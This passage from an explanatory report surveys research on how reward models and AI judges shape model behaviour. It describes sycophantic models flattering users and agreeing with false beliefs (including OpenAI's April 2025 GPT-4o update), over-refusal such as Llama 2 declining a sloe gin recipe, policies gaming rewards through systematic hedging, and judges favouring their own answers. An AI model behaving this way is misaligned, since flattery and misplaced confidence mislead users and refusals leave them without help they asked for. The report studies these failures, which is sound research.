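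An average of exponentials depends mostly on the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy under strong optimisation, even when corrections score higher on average. The model's initial probability of agreeing with a false belief also matters, because training can't amplify a behaviour that never occurs.

Under weak optimisation, only the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses matter. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap between these averages to comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that annotators prefer agreement. Strong preferences for correcting a few blatant falsehoods can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose annotators lean 55–45 towards the agreeing response in nine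 comparisons out of ten, and 95–5 towards the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection then made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the net effect on a policy depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gaps. In the one full comparison they report, a policy trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model.

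They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways it misses.

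Sycophancy can also come from training that doesn't use a reward model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint after further training. Some of that training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses without a reward model. Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Preference optimisation may therefore amplify a habit the model learned from examples.

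### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model, conspicuously sycophantic. According to OpenAI's later explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes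 favour agreeable answers.

This can happen even if no one alters the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 1.5 points from user feedback. Flattery then lowers the answer's total score by 0.5 points if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but raises it by 0.25 points if the two signals have equal weight. OpenAI's posts don't include the actual weights.

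Thumbs data also differ from ordinary preference labels because the ChatGPT user who wrote the prompt also rates the response, without a labelling guideline. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this overlap makes rewards more sycophantic, since the person who wrote the prompt is likely to share any mistake in it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI described thumbs data as a way to teach models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. It conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the result was "overly supportive but disingenuous". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

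OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. But the new reward signal had already rewarded the model for much the same kind of approval, so these users' reactions were not an independent check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and decided to launch the update.

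The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

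The episode is the best public evidence that a commercial reward favoured behaviour that went against the developer's own specification. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal from the update.

### Validation, blame and warmth

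Much of the behaviour users noticed in GPT-4o did not involve agreeing with a factual error. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a wider definition of sycophancy. They define social sycophancy as preserving a user's face to excess, where "face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. In one example, a user who couldn't find a bin in a park left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply was to take the rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and found no fault.

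*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark, compares models with people on general requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Across 11 models, responses protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human responses did. When the benchmark presented a conflict from each side, in 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Preference datasets also rewarded socially sycophantic responses, which links the behaviour to the preference labels. The link to reward models is less clear for open flattery, because the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured it no more than people did.

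A reward could also encourage agreement indirectly by favouring warmth, which OpenAI asks for in its specification. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the model's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

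The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, only the smallest model got noticeably worse. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct tone, error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The warm and cold versions of the conversations may still have differed in more than warmth.

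Ibrahim and colleagues show that a developer can train for one endorsed quality and also get a forbidden one, even though nobody labelled a false answer as better. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show what a reward model would do. They explain the effect by saying that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. If so, a reward that gives slightly too much weight to warmth could make a policy more sycophantic even if the reward contains no preference for agreement.

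### Receptiveness and deference

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) object in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that measures of social sycophancy count good manners as a fault. Psychologists call speakers receptive if they acknowledge the other person's view, look for common ground and soften their claims, whether or not they agree. Speakers are deferential if the other person's view changes their own judgement. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad, the reply "I can see why you like it, but I think it has important flaws" is receptive but not deferential, while a flat "I like the poem" is only deferential.

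The current ELEPHANT tests score three of their four dimensions largely on the manner of the response. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a grader that marks each response for the presence or absence of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The fourth dimension depends on the verdict the model gives each side in the paired conflicts.

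Isley and colleagues took Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and collected human and model responses that also blamed the poster. They scored each response for sycophancy, using the three ELEPHANT dimensions plus positivity, and separately for receptiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64. The researchers then had a model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewritten comments scored as considerably more sycophantic, even though 97.9% of them still blamed the poster.

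In a further experiment, 200 people compared original responses with receptive rewrites that reached the same verdict. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on average on a seven-point quality scale. The advantage was even larger among participants who themselves blamed the poster, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the result. Rewrites of the models' own responses gained only 0.13 points, probably because most of the originals were already receptive. Similarly, in the votes on length, extra words helped short answers much more than long ones. A reward model that learned the value of tact from blunt responses could easily overrate added tact in responses that are already tactful.

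The objection applies to some measurements much more than others. It weakens the 45-point gap between models and people, because forum comments are often blunt and part of the gap may be courtesy. It also weakens the finding that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, because the annotators may have been rewarding tact. It has little bearing on the paired conflicts, which test whether the model clears both sides. It also doesn't explain away the results of Sharma, Shapira and Ibrahim on factual questions, where a response either endorses a false claim or does not.

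Isley and colleagues measure deference by presenting the same conflict twice, once in the user's voice and once in a neutral third person. A score of 0.5 means the user's voice produced no net change in how much blame the model assigned, and a higher score means it tended to reduce the blame. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. At 0.56, the share of cases in which the user's voice reduced the blame is 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it increased the blame.

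These scores look much better than the 48% of conflicts in which ELEPHANT's models told both sides they were not in the wrong, but the models and the tests are different. A neutral retelling may still contain only the facts the user chose to mention, while the other party's version may include others. The score is also an average, so shifts towards and against the user cancel out. Isley and colleagues say their result covers only one kind of user signal and doesn't show that these models are independent in general.

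Manner and judgement are also hard to separate in practice. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. This fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that warmth also makes models more accommodating. But when the models wrote an answer and then revised its wording while keeping the judgement, they became far more receptive and their deference scores barely changed.

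Other measures come closer to testing deference than markers of politeness do. An Anthropic analysis of personal-guidance conversations with Claude, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, measured sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, matched praise to merit and spoke frankly. It found that 9% of the conversations were sycophantic, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, so they depend on which responses another model classifies as frank enough. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that research had not evaluated whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

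Whether a reward model learns to distinguish receptiveness from deference depends on the pairs it is trained on. If both responses tell the user they are wrong and the annotator picks the kinder one, the label rewards receptiveness. If the kinder response also drops the criticism, the label rewards deference as well. Ordinary preference data mix the two, but developers could separate them by collecting some pairs with the same verdict and different tones, and others with the same tone and different verdicts.

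## Confidence, hedging and refusal

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to express uncertainty when they have reason to be uncertain, and Anthropic also counts needless caveats as a fault. Researchers have found rewards that depart from this standard, some by penalising any answer that admits doubt and others by favouring answers that avoid being wrong by claiming very little.

### Hedges, vague answers and deflections

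A hedge is calibrated when the doubt it expresses matches how often such claims turn out to be wrong. If a model says "I'm about 80% sure" with each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. A vague answer, such as "several factors can affect this", claims so little that it can hardly be wrong, and it may express no doubt at all. A deflection avoids the question by refusing to answer or changing the subject. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives an example in which a user asked Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, how to make sloe gin. The model warned that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes might be toxic, and gave no recipe.

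Measures of hedging often mix different behaviours. The five-point scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts caveats, counterarguments and statements of uncertainty together, so a balanced argument and an evasive one can receive the same rating. A grading prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the maximum score for decisiveness to an answer that dodges the question. This keeps such answers from counting as hedges, but it also means that a high score doesn't always indicate a confident answer.

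Calibrated hedges help readers decide what to check. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked people obscure questions about capital cities and let them either rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up later. When the agent sounded certain only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements opening with phrases like "I'm certain". They seem to read unhedged statements as confident, so even a reward that only discourages hedges makes answers sound certain.

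Hedges have to be in the right places, though. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged exactly the turns where an AI collaborator was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct, and acceptance didn't change significantly for either wrong or correct turns.

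### What human labels reward

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd-workers rate the quality of 900 outputs and another group check them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error did. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, had a much smaller effect.

The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or with caution and uncertainty. They compared the errors that crowd-workers reported with their own careful checks of a subset. Crowd-workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of this comparison.

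Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that tone raised the quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured. The errors annotators missed are stronger evidence, because tone affected a judgement that should depend only on the facts. So annotators who mean to reward truth can reward confidence instead, just as they can reward sycophancy.

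Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's public comparisons, for phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty. The labels suggest a dislike of uncertainty rather than a liking for certainty. Phrases of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, so a response with such a phrase lost about 53% of the time. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so plain statements did best. Hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways, so the hedging may not explain all of this small difference.

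Users, too, rate refusals poorly, even when a developer might want the model to refuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Labels from such raters would count against a refusal almost regardless of the user's intent.

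### From labels to reward models and AI judges

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these four datasets. It is based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. On questions about capital cities, its average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements of certainty and −1.86 for hedged statements. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain statement. As with length, the reward model had a very strong preference even though the labels were only slightly imbalanced.

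Reward models also favour high confidence when it is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response in a benchmark and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the benchmark marked the response as good or bad. Preference data rarely contain such scores, so the models probably extended a preference for confident wording to numbers.

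A reward model can favour right answers without favouring confidence in general. Leng and colleagues trained reward models to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school maths problems, this reduced the calibration error of a Llama 3 policy by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

AI judges show a similar preference. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), every judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed certainty or uncertainty, with a larger penalty for uncertainty. The size of the effect depends partly on the judging procedure. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), rewording one of two answers to sound more assertive raised the probability that the judge chose it by 4–11 percentage points under the baseline procedure, 8–14 points under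 the most susceptible one and at most 2 points under the most resistant. The researchers attribute the largest shifts to rubric dimensions such as fluency and authority, where an assertive tone can raise scores without any change in content.

### An audit of five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer reward models still have these preferences. They compared the DeBERTa model from 2023 with four recent ones: three from the Skywork family, built on different language models, and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Most of the tests used questions with a known right answer, so the researchers could tell when a preference had led a reward model to favor a wrong answer.

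| | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise right answer beats wrong one | 49.5% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 81.2% | 75.2% |
| Verbose right answer beats wrong one | 83.7% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| Correlation of favoured confidence with correctness | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
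| Follows a user's wrong suggestion | 63% | 43% | 24% | 58% | 31% |
| Picks the right answer when the user suggests it | 60% | 84% | 96% | 99.6% | 89% |
| Spread of accuracy across answer positions (points) | 15–28 | 1–17 | 2–9 | 5–11 | 1–8 |
| Average strength of correlation with model style | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

To test hedging, the researchers began one copy of an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other with "The answer is". They proposed that a capable reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The newer models did worse than DeBERTa on this test. Averaged over four sets of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B picked the right answer about 73% of the time when both answers were direct, but 46% of the time when the right one was hedged.

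When both answers were wrong, the newer models scored the hedged version higher in only 1–28% of cases. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, at 63%. The preference for directness depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. When both versions gave the right answer, the newer models favoured the direct one in 85–100% of cases if they had ranked the direct answers correctly, and in 79–100% if they hadn't, again except for AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA.

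These results overstate how much a reward model would penalize well-placed hedges, because the researchers used the same phrase for every question, including easy ones. A reward model may also have learned from ordinary data that answers with this phrase are often wrong. The size of the penalty depends on the phrase and the question, since DeBERTa preferred plain statements much more strongly in the test with capital cities. Still, a reward model shouldn't score a right answer below a wrong one because the right answer contains a hedge.

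The newer models did better on explicit confidence labels. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer, recorded which version scored highest, and checked whether the favoured level tracked the reward model's own accuracy. DeBERTa showed essentially no correlation, and the best of the newer models reached 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The newer models reversed DeBERTa's preference for long answers. On maths problems, DeBERTa was no better than chance at telling concise right answers (171 words on average) from wrong ones (184 words), but it chose the right answer 84% of the time after a language model had expanded that answer to about 477 words. The newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid favouring length, became 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the right answer was verbose.

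The newer models don't necessarily penalise length in general. In sets of 64 ordinary responses to the same prompt, the correlation between their scores and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, far weaker than the correlations Singhal and colleagues found. The penalty may apply mainly to unusually long answers, or the rewriting may have made some solutions harder to follow.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer. They included only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so reasonable doubt about the answer couldn't explain deferring to the user's mistake. Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 24% of the time, compared with 63% for DeBERTa. AllenAI's model followed them 58% of the time, and 76% on maths questions, although it almost always picked the right answer when the user suggested it.

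The order of the options also affected the newer models' accuracy, though less than it had affected DeBERTa's. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers moved the right answer between positions A and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. When they listed the options in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the newer models usually favoured the first. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24 points between the first and last positions. No specification could justify favouring a position, because an answer is equally good wherever it appears in the list.

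Reward models had not become less sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. The researchers calculated how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models' writing, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The researchers interpret this as a preference for style, but they didn't hold content constant, so responses resembling Qwen2.5-7B's may have been better. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly penalised the style of the language model it was built from.

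A simple correction to the models' internal activations removed most of their penalty for hedging, but it could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without side effects.

### Rewards that favour saying little

A reward can also make evasive answers too attractive. If it takes off points for false claims but not for missing ones, a policy can raise its score by claiming less. This concerned the researchers behind *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), who trained models to write image captions using a judge that compares claims. To stop captions from gaming the judge through systematic hedging, they multiplied the reward by

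e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

where the excess is the number of uncertain phrases above a free allowance that grows with the caption's length. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The researchers chose the value 0.1 without tuning it separately.

A rubric rule against evasion can also remove the reward for honest uncertainty. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics automatically, checks for criteria that an evasive response could pass. "Does not fabricate data" fails the check because a response that says nothing would satisfy it. But the system's instructions also reject "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as mere hedging, and recommend checking instead whether the response states the assumed value and applies it consistently. A response could meet that criterion while presenting a guess as a fact.

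Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers. This is compatible with the penalty on hedges, because a vague answer can sound completely confident. A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure" but doesn't measure how specific an answer is could score "many factors play a role" above a specific claim with an honest hedge.

Some graders give credit for hedging itself. In Isley and colleagues' receptiveness test, a judge model scores hedging from 0 to 4 as a positive feature, counting phrases such as "I think" and "it depends". This makes sense for their purpose of measuring tact, but as a training reward it would favour doubt whether or not the evidence justified it. Preferences about uncertainty and refusal also differ between datasets.

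Part of this disagreement may come from different priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. After excluding two judges that were strongly affected by response order, they found that judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The judges differed in how much each attribute counted toward their overall choices. Two judges could therefore agree that one answer expresses more doubt but disagree about whether this makes it better.

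### A medical question with two equally accurate answers

Suppose a user asks what is causing heel pain that is worst with the first steps in the morning. Suppose 80% of people with this symptom have plantar fasciitis, a painful condition of the tissue under the foot, and the rest have something else, such as a stress fracture. One answer is "You have plantar fasciitis." The other is "This is probably plantar fasciitis, but a stress fracture is possible." Both give the same advice about when to see a doctor, and the main diagnosis in each is right for 80% of these users.

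Anthropic asks for calibration, which favours the hedged answer because the description doesn't justify certainty. OpenAI's default of expressing uncertainty also favours it. The caveat is useful because a stress fracture requires different treatment.

Suppose a reward model scores the two answers equally for content but takes off 0.24 points for the hedge. Best-of-n selection between the two would then always choose the direct answer. If a policy starts by writing each answer half the time, reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 reduces the share of hedged answers to about 8%. The policy's diagnoses are no more accurate, but it now presents nearly all of them as certain, including the one in five that are wrong.

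An allowance of one free hedge, as in the caption penalty, would protect the second answer. It would equally protect a hedge about something nobody doubts, because counting hedges doesn't show whether they are justified. A reward can check this if it has access to the right answer. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With an 80% chance of being right, the average penalties are

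- stating 100% confidence: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20
- stating 80% confidence: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- stating 50% confidence: 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.25

Under the Brier score, a model receives the lowest penalty on average when it reports its actual confidence, rather than claiming certainty or excessive doubt. A reward for correctness alone would be the same whatever confidence it reported. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on maths problems became overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, and was well calibrated when the reward used the Brier score. This method needs a known answer, and a conversation about heel pain, for example, rarely includes the eventual diagnosis. For such questions, the reward for a hedge still depends on how much the annotator or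 AI judge favours hedging.

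## Preferences that come from the pretrained model and from AI judges

Some unwritten preferences come from sources other than annotators. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, and it can keep preferences from that stage. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the judge's tendencies enter the data. A reward model can also memorise accidents of data collection, such as which language model wrote the winning response.

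### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten openly available reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the possible one-word answers by the score it gave them.

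The researchers grouped the words using a dictionary that psychologists compiled and validated. Agency words concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed. The reward models were therefore responding to what the words meant as answers, rather than favouring certain words regardless of the question.

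Both families favored communion words over agency words, but Gemma did so more strongly. On average, Gemma's top ten had 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama's had 3.7 and 2.3. A specification that asks for honest and helpful answers doesn't settle whether freedom is greater than love, so this preference is unwritten but doesn't contradict any rule.

The ten reward models also differed in their training data, which could have caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap appeared again. It was widest at the start of training, narrowed early and then levelled off. It did not close with the roughly 77,000 pairs of the Skywork collection.

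Preference labels probably don't close this gap because few of the labeled pairs are relevant to it. A dataset of coding questions and recipes contains little evidence about freedom and love. Where the labels don't determine a preference, training on them doesn't push the network far from where it started.

### A reward hidden in two language models

Christian and colleagues looked for the source of the gap in the base models. The Llama model gave higher probabilities to agency words than the Gemma model did, and the Gemma model gave higher probabilities to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

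They then turned this difference into a reward by working backwards from the ideal training solution that Shapira and colleagues also used, in which e^(r/β) multiplies each starting probability before rescaling. If π₁ is the starting model and π₂ the trained one, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β × [log π₂(response) − log π₁(response)] + a constant for each prompt

Under mild conditions, the formula gives the reward that would turn any language model π₁ into any other model π₂, even if π₂ wasn't trained from π₁. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the words with the highest implicit reward are those a developer would have to reward most to make Gemma answer like Llama.

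The raw formula gives too much importance to words that neither model would ever write. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log difference of 9.2, while the log difference for a word that rises from 10% to 60% is only 1.8. So the researchers multiplied the log difference by the word's average probability under the two models, which reduces the first word's score almost to zero and gives the second a score of 0.63. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

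The measure ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 tokens (words or pieces of words) when applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It ranked "Love" second to last, above only the double asterisk that marks bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data weakens the effect

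Christian and colleagues repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the amount of data grew. Largely removing the gap took at least about 100,000 pairs. That is more than the whole Skywork collection, which supplied the training data for all four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

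The figure of 100,000 applies to these two base models and these two groups of words. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the other two at the largest quantity of data. Different researchers trained two other reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on more than 630,000 pairs, and the gap between them was still striking. The training method they used is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's preferences.

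These experiments give stronger evidence that reward models inherit preferences than that this inheritance matters in practice. The researchers measured the scores given to one-word answers, not the behaviour of policies trained on those scores. A preference for the word "Freedom" in answer to an abstract question might have little influence on a reply about tax forms. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words, though they call that evidence preliminary.

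### The order of the answers

An AI judge is another pretrained model, and it adds its own tendencies to the process. The easiest to demonstrate is an order effect, in which the judge's choice depends on which response it reads first. Researchers test for this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. If it picks whichever response comes first both times, it is choosing based on position.

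Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half, using pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with human labels. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the worst. A gap of 0.083 means that one position won about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason first may do better or worse.

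An average near one half can hide reversals in both directions, so Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the responses changed the verdict. The median judge reversed its verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini reversed itself in 38% of the JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed themselves less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Repeating the question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal this problem. Qwen 3 8B, for example, almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same.

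The size and even the direction of position bias depend on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38. On MT-Bench, however, Haiku's imbalance was only 0.041. The third judge, GPT-4o-mini, also mostly favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

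The effect of order can also depend on other features of the responses. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie whenever both responses were the same plain text, but their verdicts depended on order when one response displayed citations. For GPT-5.5, the share of wins for the response with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. A test with identical responses can therefore miss an order effect that appears when the responses differ.

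A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn to prefer the first or second response in a pair. The order effect that Fein and colleagues found in reward models concerned answer options within a question. An AI judge that compares two responses can favour one position, but if the developer randomises the order, this mostly adds noise to the labels. It does more harm when order is linked to something else. Suppose a judge picks the second response regardless of content in 10% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest. If a new model's responses always come second, they win 55% of comparisons without being any better.

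The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and trust only the verdicts that agree. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), this lowered accuracy by 4–13 points on an adversarial benchmark in which one response was clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts along with the unreliable ones.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Researchers have often reported that AI judges favour their own responses, a tendency called self-preference. The simplest test is to count how often a judge picks its own response. This can't distinguish self-preference from good judgement, because a strong model's responses often are better.

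*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality by taking the score a judge gives its own responses and subtracting an independent "gold" judgement of the same responses. Another way is to use questions with known answers and look only at cases where the judge was wrong and its competitor was right, so that a judge's vote for its own answer is certainly a mistake.

Such a mistake may still have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't solve a maths problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and would then make similar mistakes about anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again. They define self-preference as the difference:

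probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

Both answers are compared with the same better answer. For open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, other language models judged which response was better.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
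| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended requests | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
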